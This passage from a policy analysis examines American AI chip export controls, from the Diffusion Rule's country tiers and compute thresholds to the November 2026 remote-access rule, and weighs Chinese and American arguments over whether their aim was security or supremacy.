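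Supporters of compute thresholds usually reply that the number is only meant to pick out models for closer examination. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from a body representing leading AI companies, accepts compute thresholds "at best" as "an initial filter". That is a good defence of Biden's reporting requirement, because the developer of a harmless model that was picked out lost some time on paperwork. It is a weaker defence of the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights. The threshold was just as inaccurate there, but a mistake would have done much more harm, because a foreign company could have been refused a harmless model whose training had used too much compute.

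### Safety rules and access rules

Chinese experts may distinguish between a threshold that triggers tests for every developer and a threshold or quota that determines which countries can obtain the technology. This would explain why Chinese scientists endorsed compute thresholds in 2024 while the Foreign Ministry condemned the country tiers in 2025. No Chinese expert is known to have stated the distinction in those terms, so this is an inference.

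Xiao Qian comes close to this position. She is deputy director of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy and vice-dean of an institute that Xue Lan directs. Her April 2026 article, *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, responded to American complaints that Chinese companies were training models on the output of American ones, a technique called distillation. She argued that security in Washington was no longer only about managing risks but also about "defining who gets access to advanced technologies". She accepted that governments must manage AI risks, but wanted to stop security arguments from becoming "tools of exclusion". The article does not mention compute thresholds or the Diffusion Rule.

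Her argument depends on telling genuine safety restrictions from excuses for exclusion, but she does not explain how to do so. Chinese experts also propose restricting access, so that alone cannot be the test. Four days before her article appeared, the scientists in London finished a statement recommending identity checks for users of the models most capable of cyberattacks. Z.AI let vetted security partners examine its GLM-5.3 model, then offered wider access, and finally published the weights. A more workable test is whether a restriction depends on what a model can do and how a user behaves, or on the user's nationality. The Diffusion Rule used both kinds of criteria, including a company's security practices and the location of its headquarters.

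In Guancha.cn's August 2026 interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China*, Cai Cuihong, a specialist in American studies at Fudan University, proposed that China and the United States develop common methods for testing frontier models, though she thought cooperation on advanced chips, training data and core model capability unlikely in the near term. Testers could check whether a model contains malicious code, makes biological and chemical weapons easier to obtain, or departs from human goals while carrying out a task. The two governments could also notify each other of serious accidents. She said they could do all this without touching commercial secrets or core technologies.

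Cai's proposal fits capability tests much better than compute thresholds. An evaluator can test a finished model without learning what hardware its developer used. To enforce a compute threshold across borders, each government would need to know roughly how much computing power the other side's companies had used, and a Chinese company might have to reveal how many advanced chips it had and where it got them. That information is sensitive while the United States restricts sales of those chips. This may be one reason Chinese frameworks have settled on capability, though she did not say so, and the fact that compute is a technically weak measure would be reason enough.

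No known Chinese response to the 2026 American proposals to slow the training of frontier models accepts or rejects a threshold based on training compute. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked Washington to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development. A September issue of AI Safety in China covered the subject, along with version 3.0 of the national framework and the Chinese-American talks on AI.

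## The American case for the tiers, and whether the aim was security or supremacy

American officials defended the country tiers as a way to keep advanced chips and models from reaching hostile states through third countries. China's Foreign Ministry said the real purpose was supremacy. The record supports much of both descriptions, since the officials behind the rule openly treated an American lead in AI as part of national security.

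### Why officials wanted a worldwide rule

The first concern was diversion, in which a permitted buyer passes controlled goods to a forbidden one. From October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) required a licence for sales of advanced chips to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operated. The rule worked only if the seller knew who owned the buyer. According to the Carnegie Endowment, officials feared that Chinese institutions were building data centres abroad through shell companies, or renting chips from foreign cloud providers.

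A worldwide licence requirement would have let BIS examine most large orders before the chips shipped. Barath Harithas of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained in *The AI Diffusion Framework* that officials could not watch every data centre, so they also used caps to try to reduce the surplus of chips that might leak to China. Hmaidi and Chang, in *US swings boldly to block China’s AI progress*, a February 2025 commentary for MERICS, similarly expected a country with a limited supply to be reluctant to resell any of it to China. On this reasoning, a cap makes sense even for a country with no record of smuggling, because smugglers can move to wherever chips are plentiful.

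Officials considered stolen model weights an even greater risk, because a thief can copy weights and send them anywhere at once, while chips have to be carried across a border. BIS gave the example of a terrorist organisation, which could keep a stolen model's full abilities permanently. Whoever holds the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily than someone who uses the model over the internet. BIS therefore planned to refuse most recipients outside the top tier and to require security measures even of allied companies that stored the weights. But a developer that kept its weights in the United States needed no export licence, even if its defences against hackers were poor.

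BIS also saw a safety benefit in delay. If the most advanced weights and the largest clusters spread abroad in stages, researchers would have time to study each generation of models and develop protections first. This is the best justification for keeping most countries about a year behind the frontier, because it applies even when the foreign buyer is honest and competent. But the delay improves safety only if somebody uses the year for that research, and BIS did not make the delay conditional on that.

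Defenders could also call the rule generous. It left small orders almost unrestricted and offered larger allocations to companies and governments that met its conditions. Companies in parts of the Middle East and Central Asia had previously needed a licence for any advanced chip, as CSIS pointed out, and could now place small orders without one. The Carnegie Endowment traced the system of validated companies to the deal over G42, the Emirati firm that gave up its Chinese equipment in return for American chips. That deal took months to negotiate, and officials wanted a standard procedure that other companies could follow without separate diplomatic negotiations.

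### Anthropic's argument for keeping the rule

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, supported the rule more strongly than almost any other company. Its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), sent to the Commerce Department on 29 April, called the rule essential to "winning strategic competition with China" and to stopping smuggling. The company wanted the Trump administration to tighten the rule and keep it in force during any revision, arguing that Chinese firms would use a pause to stockpile chips.

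The argument starts from the claim that more computing power produces more capable models. Anthropic expected AI with the intellectual abilities of a Nobel Prize winner as early as late 2026 or 2027, and thought the first country to develop it would gain a decisive strategic advantage. It also described a direct danger, reporting that in its tests Claude 3.7 Sonnet had given better advice than earlier models on key steps towards making a biological weapon, although it still made several critical errors. If such models are about to become much more capable, a government has reason to care who can train them.

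Anthropic's evidence of smuggling varied in quality. In the most relevant case, according to Anthropic, Singapore prosecutors alleged that local firms had arranged a $390 million scheme to transfer servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Anthropic also cited reports of several smuggling operations that regularly handled deals worth more than $100 million each. Another case involved 53,000 banned chips that went to China through a South Korean company, but they were worth $12 million, or about $230 each. Anthropic's own estimate for 1,700 H100s works out at about $23,500 a chip, so the South Korean shipments can't have been mainly processors for training large models. Anthropic also cited an article about a smuggler who hid processors in a false pregnancy bump, but according to the article's headline, they were Intel CPUs.

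Anthropic thought the small-order exception was too generous. An order of just under 1,700 H100s would cost about $40 million and need no review. The allowance applied to each buyer each year, so ten shell companies that escaped detection could together have bought 17,000 chips in a year. That is a third of a country's three-year cap, and none of those chips would have counted toward it. BIS had added some protection by requiring direct sales to the final owner, a certificate from the buyer and notice of larger shipments, but Anthropic still wanted a lower limit. The exception made the rule easier on universities and hospitals but also easier to evade, so tightening it to prevent evasion would have affected those institutions too.

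The company also proposed letting countries with strong controls change tiers and obtain more chips. It suggested that governments sign agreements to prevent smuggling, align their export controls with American ones and stop their companies from working with the Chinese military. This would have made the tiers less rigid, but Washington would still have decided which countries moved.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in the outcome. It competed with Chinese developers, and it noted that a chip shortage, which fewer exports would ease, was limiting the computing power available to American laboratories. It was also outside the government, and it was writing to the new Trump administration three months after the rule came out, repeatedly praising Trump's first-term policies. Its comment is therefore better evidence of how a leading supporter understood the rule than of why Biden's officials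 wrote it.

### American objections to the cost

Nvidia's objections were mainly commercial. In a statement published when the rule came out, Nvidia's vice president of government affairs, Ned Finkle, accused the Biden administration of trying to "rig market outcomes and stifle competition". He said the rule only looked like an anti-China measure and would do nothing for American security. He worried that Washington would control how American companies designed and sold their products worldwide and weaken them against foreign competitors. He did not object to Washington favouring some countries over others.

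Finkle also complained, misleadingly, that the rule covered technology already found in gaming computers. BIS already had a licence exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centres, and it extended that exception to every destination except Macau, the arms-embargoed countries and companies based there. Most buyers of gaming hardware outside China would have noticed no difference.

Nvidia had a lot to lose from the rule. Fortune (2025) reported that the company earned more from chips sold abroad than in the United States, and that 17 per cent of its revenue came from China. Nvidia, Microsoft and Oracle had lobbied against the rule, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, said it would hurt their business.

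Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, wrote a series of attacks on the plan. In *Flood the Zone or Circle the Wagons*, Glueck (2024) warned that it would hand most of the world's advanced AI projects to China. In *Export Control Diffusion Confusion*, Glueck (2025) predicted that it would be among the most destructive regulations ever to hit the American technology industry. CSIS attributed the strength of Oracle's opposition to its planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia, which would probably have exceeded the limit of 7 per cent of a company's computing power in any one middle-tier country.

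Oracle accepted the goal of American primacy. Glueck (2025), in *America Last*, described beating China in AI as the defining economic and security issue of the time, and saw the industry and those who favoured a hard line on China as agreeing on that point. He thought Washington should pursue the goal by selling as much American technology as possible. Chinese commentators reasonably cited such warnings as evidence that the rule would fail, but Oracle's criticism does not support the Foreign Ministry's complaint that American supremacy was the wrong goal.

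### American and European objections to the ranking

Some critics outside China objected to the ranking. Harithas compared the three groups to passengers on a train, with the top tier in first class, the middle tier in coach and China left on the platform. In this comparison, a middle-tier company that met the security standards and cut its Chinese suppliers could move up to business class, but not to first class.

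Harithas objected mainly to the message this sent. Supporters of the rule often pointed out that few middle-tier countries were likely to train the most advanced models anyway. He answered that telling a country it was never going to win is very different from telling it "you are not allowed to try". He expected India and the Gulf states to resent a public reminder that no amount of investment would put them in the front rank, and warned that Washington could turn middle-tier countries into "reluctant vassals".

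Hmaidi and Chang saw Cold War thinking in the division of the world into blocs. They argued that middle-tier countries would have to choose between accepting the limits on American chips and joining the campaign against China's technological ambitions. The rule also treated members of the EU's single market differently. A cloud company serving customers in Austria, for example, might have moved its data centres to Germany to avoid the quota. Hmaidi and Chang still thought the quotas were high enough to make little difference in the short run. They blamed the bad feeling in many European capitals on Washington's decision to impose the rules unilaterally.

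A higher cap could answer a complaint about cost, which depends on a forecast of lost sales or cancelled data centres. It would not answer an objection to ranking countries, which holds even if the cap never prevents a purchase. Fortune (2025) listed Mexico, Switzerland, Poland and Israel among the close partners that faced limits. A Polish minister who never expected to need 50,000 chips could still ask why Poland had a quota and Germany did not.

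When the Commerce Department dropped the rule in May 2025, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) objected first that the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with regulation, and then that it would have downgraded dozens of countries to "second-tier status". The second objection is the most striking American admission about the tiers, since BIS had written them. But by then BIS answered to a president from the other party, who had good reason to discredit his predecessor's work. The statement is good evidence that Beijing was not alone in objecting that the rule ranked countries. It is not evidence of why Biden's officials chose the tiers, and BIS's stated concern was the effect on American diplomacy.

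The American critics also differed from Guo Jiakun, the Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, on the remedy. Both Guo and Harithas described a hierarchy, but Guo objected to American supremacy as such, while Harithas wanted Washington to keep control of the world's AI infrastructure for longer by offering middle-tier countries a better deal. He recommended a new group, "Tier 2A", with larger allocations for countries that had invested heavily in data centres and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly.

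### Evidence that Washington wanted primacy

Official references to American leadership are only limited evidence that the aim was supremacy. The Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in 2018, states that national security requires the United States to maintain its leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing. BIS issued the Diffusion Rule under that law, so it had a legal reason to mention leadership whatever its officials privately wanted.

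Senior politicians and advisers could speak more freely. In BIS's announcement of the rule, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, described a "national security responsibility to preserve and extend American AI leadership". Stopping smuggling alone would not require extending that lead. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia blasts Biden’s new AI restrictions as ‘misguided’* also quotes the White House as saying it was essential not to "offshore this critical technology". Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo put more weight on adversaries, as she had a year earlier when discussing foreign customers of American clouds.

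The limits on American companies are stronger evidence, because smuggling does not explain them well. If an American cloud company with a Universal authorisation put 60 per cent of its AI computing power in Germany, it would break the requirement to keep half in the United States, while a German competitor could keep all of its chips in Germany. American ownership does not make a chip in Germany easier to steal. BIS argued that any export, even to an ally with good controls, creates some risk, but that would be equally true of the German company's chips.

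A desire to keep training capacity on American soil explains the requirement much better. Anthropic defended it by arguing that the rule's limits would ensure that the coming expansion of AI infrastructure took place "in America and by American firms". It compared AI data centres to solar panels and batteries, which American companies had developed and Chinese companies now dominated. This is an argument about industrial policy, but industrial policy can also serve security, since a government that depends on foreign data centres could lose access to them in a war. CSIS, using figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the United States already had more than half of the world's AI data centre capacity and the top tier as a whole had over three quarters. The limits would have helped preserve this distribution, which favoured the United States.

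The lack of a clear route into the top tier also supports the Chinese reading. BIS described what the favoured countries had in common, but neither its explanation of the rule nor the Q&A on its information page set out a measurable test for joining them or a way for a government to apply. A country could only move up to a separate list, with up to double the normal cap. Anthropic's proposal to let countries change tiers and CSIS's call for "clear graduation requirements" are both consistent with the rule lacking a clear route to the top tier.

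BIS was inconsistent about what the top-tier countries had in common. For the chip controls, its second criterion was common security and foreign policy interests. For the controls on weights, it said the same countries qualified partly because their companies would use AI in ways that might bring significant economic benefits, a criterion Singapore could easily claim to meet. The different wording may be a drafting error, but it suggests that officials were describing a list of trusted partners and had no precise standard that any country could meet.

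This does not prove that officials meant to exclude other countries permanently. BIS has long sorted countries into groups for export control, usually by amending its regulations without an application process, and it could have added Poland or Singapore to the top tier in the same way. But governments outside that tier had no published criteria to meet, and membership remained at Washington's discretion.

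The ceiling on validated companies also suggests that security was not the only aim. In its announcement, BIS promised that secure and responsible foreign organisations would have access to the large clusters needed to train the most advanced models. Under the rule, a middle-tier company that met every security requirement could have only enough chips in any one country for a cluster about a generation behind. If the only worry had been that chips might leak, that company should have had the same access as a German one. BIS's argument for a staged release does not explain the difference, because it applied equally to Germany, which faced no such ceiling.

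### Evidence that Washington wanted security

By capping chip sales to most countries, Washington was accepting lower revenue for American companies in return for tighter control over where the chips would go. This is an important point in Washington's favour, because it counts against the idea that the rule was simply meant to help American business. A government that wanted the largest possible share of the world market would have followed Oracle's advice and sold chips to almost everyone. The Carnegie Endowment described the rule as an attempt to balance that commercial goal against the fear that powerful AI would spread to countries that were not trusted partners. Officials could have accepted the lost revenue to protect either security or the American lead in training the best models.

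US officials did not expect the sacrifice to be large. According to the Carnegie Endowment, they believed China could not export many advanced AI chips while its own needs were unmet, and that Huawei had apparently built no data centres abroad with its most advanced processors. Middle-tier buyers would therefore have few alternatives, which gave Washington "substantial leverage" to demand its own standards. Washington could use that leverage for security, for example by making a data centre in Jakarta vet its staff. But it was also using its dominance to set terms, which was a large part of what Beijing objected to.

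Many of the security conditions had a clear protective purpose, and American companies had to meet them too. According to CSIS, a company had to meet 19 requirements to build data centres abroad under a single authorisation, including reporting where it installed its chips, securing them in transit, vetting staff and disposing of chips safely. It also had to limit how quickly data could leave the systems that held model weights, which would make the weights harder to steal. A rule about disposing of old chips would give an American company no obvious advantage over foreign rivals. The purpose of the ban on relying on Chinese suppliers is more ambiguous, because Chinese networking equipment might help spies, but excluding it would also take business from Chinese companies.

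Exempting open weights looks at first like strong evidence against a plan for supremacy, since people in China could use them too. BIS argued that open models helped small research groups and companies, and let independent experts study risks. BIS also exempted open models that users had adapted with relatively little extra training.

However, Washington gave up little by granting the exemption in January 2025. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10^26 operations and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. It said the benefits outweighed the risks "for now" and promised to keep watching. The exemption shows that officials were willing to let useful AI spread when they thought it was safely behind the frontier, but they never had to decide whether to do so when an open model threatened the American lead.

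### How both could be true

The documents don't show what each official privately wanted, and there may have been no single motive. The Carnegie Endowment described a long, sometimes contentious process of compromise among government agencies. One official might have supported the caps to curb smuggling and another to keep data centres in the United States. Bureau of Industry and Security officials could have published a common set of reasons without agreeing on which mattered most.

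The declared aims and the design support the conclusion that Washington wanted both to keep advanced chips and model weights away from China and to stay ahead of everyone, including its friends. Concern about diversion best explains the worldwide licences and the checks on buyers, while the wish to stay ahead best explains the requirement that American companies keep half of their computing power at home. The caps served both aims. Guo was right that one purpose was to maintain an American lead, but the evidence does not support his claim that security was only a cover for it.

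For many of the rule's supporters, security and supremacy were hardly separate aims. If whoever first builds very powerful AI gains a decisive military and economic advantage, as Anthropic argued, then staying ahead is a form of defence. Hmaidi and Chang, who were critical of the rule, also saw the aims as connected. They thought the rule equated keeping advanced technology from China with ensuring that the United States continued to "call the shots in AI", and that Western allies shared the first of these aims but few accepted the second.

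The link between security and an American lead is persuasive only to someone who trusts the United States. A Japanese official might reasonably feel safer if the United States stays ahead of China. A Chinese official who accepts the same premise about powerful AI has to conclude that American security requires Chinese inferiority, and will call that supremacy even if the Americans are sincere. India was neither a treaty ally that the lead would protect nor the rival that Washington feared, but the rule would still have limited its computing power.

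## Whether the hierarchy was permanent

The claim that the American rules fixed a permanent hierarchy in computing power is hard to sustain because neither rule lasted. Executive Order 14110 was in force for less than fifteen months. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had proposed a regulation to make the order's reporting duty permanent, but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order. The Diffusion Rule's country caps never took effect. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the BIS regulation that formally removed the Diffusion Rule in November, noted that the rule had "never been enforced".

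Chinese scholars who followed American policy after the rescission concluded that Washington had changed its instruments but kept its purpose. The repeals show only that the rules were not permanent. The aim behind them can continue if successive governments pursue it, and an advantage in chips can also outlast the rules, since a country that has fallen behind does not catch up as soon as a regulation lapses.

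### Three readings from Chinese institutes

The earliest assessment came within days of the rescission from the China Institute of Contemporary International Relations (2025), a Beijing research body under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Its technology team wrote that the rule was repealed because Nvidia and other companies disliked it and the administration thought it would damage cooperation with allies and push some countries towards China. Over several months, the team added, the American debate had moved from amending the rule to abolishing it. But on the day BIS dropped the rule, it also issued guidance on overseas AI chips, which the team took as a preview of future regulations. The team predicted that export controls on China would "only tighten, never loosen".

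The team summed up the American strategy in two Chinese terms from an old saying about managing money. *Kaiyuan*, "opening the source", meant spreading American technology around the world, and is also the Chinese term for open-source software. *Jieliu*, "cutting off the flow", meant stopping the spread of Chinese AI. (The English translation renders *jieliu* as "diversion", which does not refer here to chip smuggling.) The team therefore expected Washington to promote American exports to third countries and obstruct Chinese suppliers there.

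Yao Xu and Li Chenyao described a different kind of continuity in *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift*, published in March 2026 by their research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance. They called the Diffusion Rule largely defensive and Trump's measures "more aggressive and transactional". To them, the United States seemed to be moving towards "a global licensing system centered on Washington", in which a country might need the White House's approval to build important data centres or train a frontier model. The system they described would still be a hierarchy, with Washington at the top and nearly every other country an applicant that might have to offer investment as well as political alignment.

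Cai Cuihong, the deputy director of the same centre, told Guancha.cn in August 2026 that three administrations had all treated China as America's most important strategic competitor in AI. Trump's first administration restricted particular companies, such as Huawei. Biden's controlled the items that determine how capable a country's AI can become, including high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. Trump's second administration added a contest over whose technology the rest of the world would adopt. Cai said that Trump's revocation of some of Biden's AI orders was "in no sense" a relaxation towards China.

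The Beijing team made the riskiest prediction, because one clear loosening of the controls would count against it. Yao and Li's claim depends on whether Washington acquires the power they describe. Cai's premise is the hardest to refute, since an American government could tighten its controls, trade them away or relax them to sell more chips, and still regard China as its main competitor. But that premise concerns only China, and the hierarchy also covered countries such as Poland and Brazil. The agreement among the three readings is weaker evidence than it seems, since two come from the same university centre and the third from a state-affiliated body.

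### Huawei's chips "anywhere in the world"

BIS's guidance was the first test of whether the hierarchy was permanent. According to Global Times' *US claim of using Huawei AI chips ‘anywhere’ breaks its export controls* (2025), BIS declared on 13 May 2025 that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips "anywhere in the world" violated American export controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists two companion documents from the same day, one about American chips used to train AI models and the other about preventing chip diversion.

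An American agency could make such a claim about a Chinese chip because of General Prohibition 10 of the US export regulations, which forbids anyone to take part in a transaction involving a controlled item if they know, or have reason to know, that the item has been involved in a violation of those regulations. BIS reasoned that Huawei had probably designed or made its Ascend chips with American technology and without the necessary licence. On that view, the violation happened before the chip was sold, and anyone who later bought or used it risked committing another. Yao and Li stressed that the prohibition has no time limit and applies anywhere.

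He Yongqian, a spokeswoman for the Commerce Ministry, called the guidance "unilateral bullying" and told Washington to correct its wrongdoing at once. In the same statement, summarised in MLex's *China vows decisive action amid US restrictions on Huawei AI chips* (2025), she promised resolute measures to protect Chinese companies. By 16 May, BIS had updated its press release, omitting the sentence about use anywhere in the world and warning companies about the risks of using advanced Chinese chips. The legal theory stayed the same, but BIS no longer presented every use as a settled violation.

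Li Yong, a researcher at the China Association of International Trade, came closest to addressing the question of hierarchy when he told Global Times that the United States was using its hegemony to "curb other countries' autonomy in choosing alternative technologies". The Diffusion Rule would have limited how many American chips Malaysia could buy, while BIS's guidance discouraged Malaysia from buying Huawei's. Together they would have restricted a country much more than either alone, but no country was ever subject to both because BIS dropped the caps when it issued the guidance.

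The episode supports the Beijing team's prediction and its idea of cutting off the flow. It gives weaker support to the claim that Washington kept ranking countries, because a company in Germany faced the same legal risk from an Ascend chip as one in Kenya, and neither government could reduce that risk by aligning more closely with Washington.

### Chips for China, case by case

In January 2026, BIS agreed to consider some applications to sell advanced AI chips to China case by case, which the Beijing team had ruled out. It had previously presumed that it would refuse such applications. To qualify, a chip had to have a total processing performance (TPP, the measure used in the Diffusion Rule) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Yao and Li name Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 and faster memory.

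The strict conditions required sellers to serve American customers first, keep the chips from military users and submit them to independent testing. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the volume sold in the United States. Zhao Chenchen and colleagues at the Chinese law firm Han Kun told clients in April that this was a limited easing and that American controls remained under "high pressure".

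It was still an easing, and American critics of China also saw it as one. Maxwell Roberts of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a Washington think tank, warned that the sales could greatly increase a rival's computing power. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS thought the administration had conceded too much.

The possible quantities were large. In March 2026 Bloomberg reported, in an article that Yao and Li cite, that officials were considering a limit of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese customer. At about 15,800 TPP a chip, that comes to:

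75,000 × 15,800 ≈ 1.2 billion TPP.

Much of the ranking that put China at the bottom in January 2025 no longer held a year later. The Diffusion Rule's default cap for an entire middle-tier country was 790 million TPP over three years, and a single Chinese company might have bought 50% more than BIS had planned to allow all of Poland. Officials could still refuse any application, however, and approval did not guarantee that the chips would be delivered.

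Yao and Li replied that a complete cut-off could speed up China's own chip industry, whereas limits on volume and performance "could keep them in a long-term follower position" at lower cost. By that reasoning, Washington would be selling chips to keep China behind, the same reason it had once refused to sell them. The argument is plausible, and Nvidia had made a commercial version of it for years. But if refusals and sales both count as containment, no decision about sales could be evidence against the theory. The January policy contradicts the prediction that controls would never loosen, even if the officials who made it still wanted China to stay behind.

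### The licensing plan of March 2026

On 5 March 2026, Bloomberg reported that BIS was drafting a new worldwide rule on AI chips. The draft sorted purchases by size, measured in Nvidia's GB300, a much faster chip than the H100. According to the press accounts that Yao and Li collected, it had three levels:

- Purchases of fewer than 1,000 chips would go through a lighter procedure, probably a licence exception with checks on the buyer.
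- Larger projects would need advance approval from the US government before anyone could apply for a licence.
- A company wanting more than 200,000 chips would need security guarantees from its host government and would have to make a "matching investment" in American AI.

A German company wanting 250,000 chips would have had to meet the same conditions as an Indian one. The draft would therefore have abolished the privileges of the Diffusion Rule's top tier and left only the United States above other countries. Yao and Li gave the example of Nscale, a British company that planned to supply Microsoft with computing power from 200,000 GB300s and would have had to open its European sites to American scrutiny.

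The United States had tied chips to investment before. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to two companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The Emirates had accepted American security conditions, including the removal of Huawei equipment, and promised to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over a decade. Saif Khan, a former security official under Biden, worried that a worldwide licence requirement would give the administration "negotiation leverage with allies" rather than serve security, a concern close to the Chinese complaint.

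Parts of Yao and Li's description are guesswork. They extrapolated from existing inspection powers and a bill in Congress to suggest that American officials might enter foreign data centres to read operating logs, or track each chip's location. They hedged these suggestions with words such as "may" and "likely", but not their conclusion that the United States "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents".

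The draft lasted about a week after it leaked. A White House official told Axios that it did not reflect what Trump had said about export controls, and another called it a very early set of ideas. On 13 March the Office of Management and Budget, which reviews draft regulations for the president, listed it as withdrawn. Some officials had evidently wanted a system much like the one Yao and Li described, and others had stopped it. Yao and Li acknowledged the withdrawal in their article, published on 24 March, but expected the draft's ideas to survive in later policy.

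### Selling the American package

Three days after the withdrawal, the Commerce Department opened a new phase of the American AI Exports Program, which Trump had ordered in July 2025. It invited groups of American companies to propose packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications to sell abroad. Some groups would keep a full range ready for any customer, while others would form for a particular deal and supply only what that deal required. The Commerce Secretary would choose the groups after consulting the secretaries of state and energy, among others.

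The programme fits the "opening the source" half of the Beijing team's account almost exactly. It fits a compute hierarchy less well, because Washington was helping companies sell more chips, whereas under the Diffusion Rule it had planned to ration them to most countries. A government that buys the whole package gets more computing power, but it may find it hard to change suppliers afterwards. Yao and Li were referring to this dependence when they wrote that computing power was becoming a resource that could be "tied to political and economic alignment". Di Dongsheng had recommended six months earlier that Beijing take much the same approach, using Chinese models and subsidies.

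Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, on testing frontier models for their cyber capabilities, did not address other countries' computing power. Its history is relevant because it shows that he would not sign a safety measure if he thought it would hinder the American lead over China. According to the four Fudan University commentators, including Yao, he called off a signing planned for May because he disliked parts of the draft. He told reporters he did not want to "get in the way of that lead".

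The June order also lets developers work with the government to choose "trusted partners" who receive the strongest models first. Anthropic had already given about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. If Washington began deciding which foreign hospitals and banks got such access, a new hierarchy could form based on access to finished models, even without limits on chips. The Fudan commentators warned of a related danger, that security assessments might become "a new tool of political selection". So far, participation is voluntary for developers, and the order rules out mandatory licensing of new models.

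### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its long-promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. The new rule calls AI "super intelligence", in line with an earlier executive order. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is unusual for an agency announcing its own regulation.

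Its main target is the rental of chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, wherever it is, if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's analysis, gives the threshold as a total of 12 million TPP, counted across all data centres that work together as one. In H100s, that is:

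12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At the rate of useful work assumed earlier for an H100, 760 chips would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips abroad for research or a modest product, but not enough to train a frontier model. INF Tech, the Shanghai start-up with reported access to around 2,300 advanced chips, would have at least three times the limit. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. Commercial recommender systems are exempt, so a Chinese social media company can keep using foreign data centres to recommend videos.

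BIS also introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it saw a high risk of diversion. The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the national security adviser. Much of the Diffusion Rule disappeared at the same time, but not all of it:

| Part of the Diffusion Rule | Position since 19 November 2026 |
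|---|---|
| Worldwide licence requirement for chips, with the country caps that depended on it | Removed |
| Control on closed model weights above 10^26 operations | Removed |
| American jurisdiction over advanced chips made abroad, whatever their destination | Kept |
| Licence exception for manufacturers | Kept |

The repeal removed the country tiers that China's Foreign Ministry had attacked but kept the long-arm jurisdiction, the target of the Commerce Ministry's most accurate criticism in January 2025. Poland and Switzerland, which would have had quotas, are not among the countries that need a licence. But BIS restored the older licence requirements for countries it lists as security, missile or arms-embargo concerns, including some in Central Asia. Under the Diffusion Rule, a university in Kazakhstan could have placed a small order without a licence. It probably needs one again now,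 which would leave it worse off than under the rule.

A smaller ranking has replaced the old one. In the five named countries, the new requirement depends on who owns the buyer. An American company can receive chips at its data centre in Malaysia without this licence if the exporter reports the shipment, but a Malaysian or Japanese company there has to apply. BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and with "downgrading the country’s status in the U.S. export control regime". Eighteen months earlier, BIS had condemned the Diffusion Rule for "downgrading" dozens of countries to second-tier status. Yao and Li's account of a system centred on Washington looks more plausible after November than it did when the March draft collapsed, though the published reason for singling out the five countries is diversion, and the rule does not require investment from them.

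#### Beijing's reply

The Foreign and Commerce ministries both responded on 17 November. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, who in January 2025 had accused Washington of splitting the world into tiers, now accused it of long-arm jurisdiction, overstretching national security and interfering in normal trade between China and other countries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The Commerce Ministry made similar accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

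Neither report mentions tiers, supremacy or a development divide. The omission is surprising, because four of the five named countries are developing economies by most definitions and Washington had just threatened to downgrade others. Timing may explain it, since both spokespeople appealed to understandings already reached between the two sides, and Xi was to host Trump in Shenzhen two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported a warm meeting on 19 November, the day the rule took effect, with big disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved.

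Yang Lin, chief computing analyst at the Chinese brokerage Guotai Haitong, described the rule as extending American controls from the physical export of chips to the use of computing services. In an interview reported by 王 (2026), in *国泰海通计算机首席分析师杨林：BIS强化先进算力远程访问管制，国产算力链有望受益*, he said he expected it to speed up China's move to its own chips and advised investors to look at Huawei's Ascend suppliers. His forecast repeats the early 2025 argument that the controls would defeat their own purpose, though a broker has a commercial interest in making it.

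### Where the number 10^26 went

Separately, Trump removed the 10^26 threshold from federal reporting policy when he revoked Biden's order, and BIS removed it from the export regulations when it deleted the control on model weights in November 2026. The two American measures of 2026 use different criteria. The June order directs officials to identify the most advanced models through classified tests of their cyber capabilities, while the November rule counts the capacity that a data centre makes available, whatever its customers train with it.

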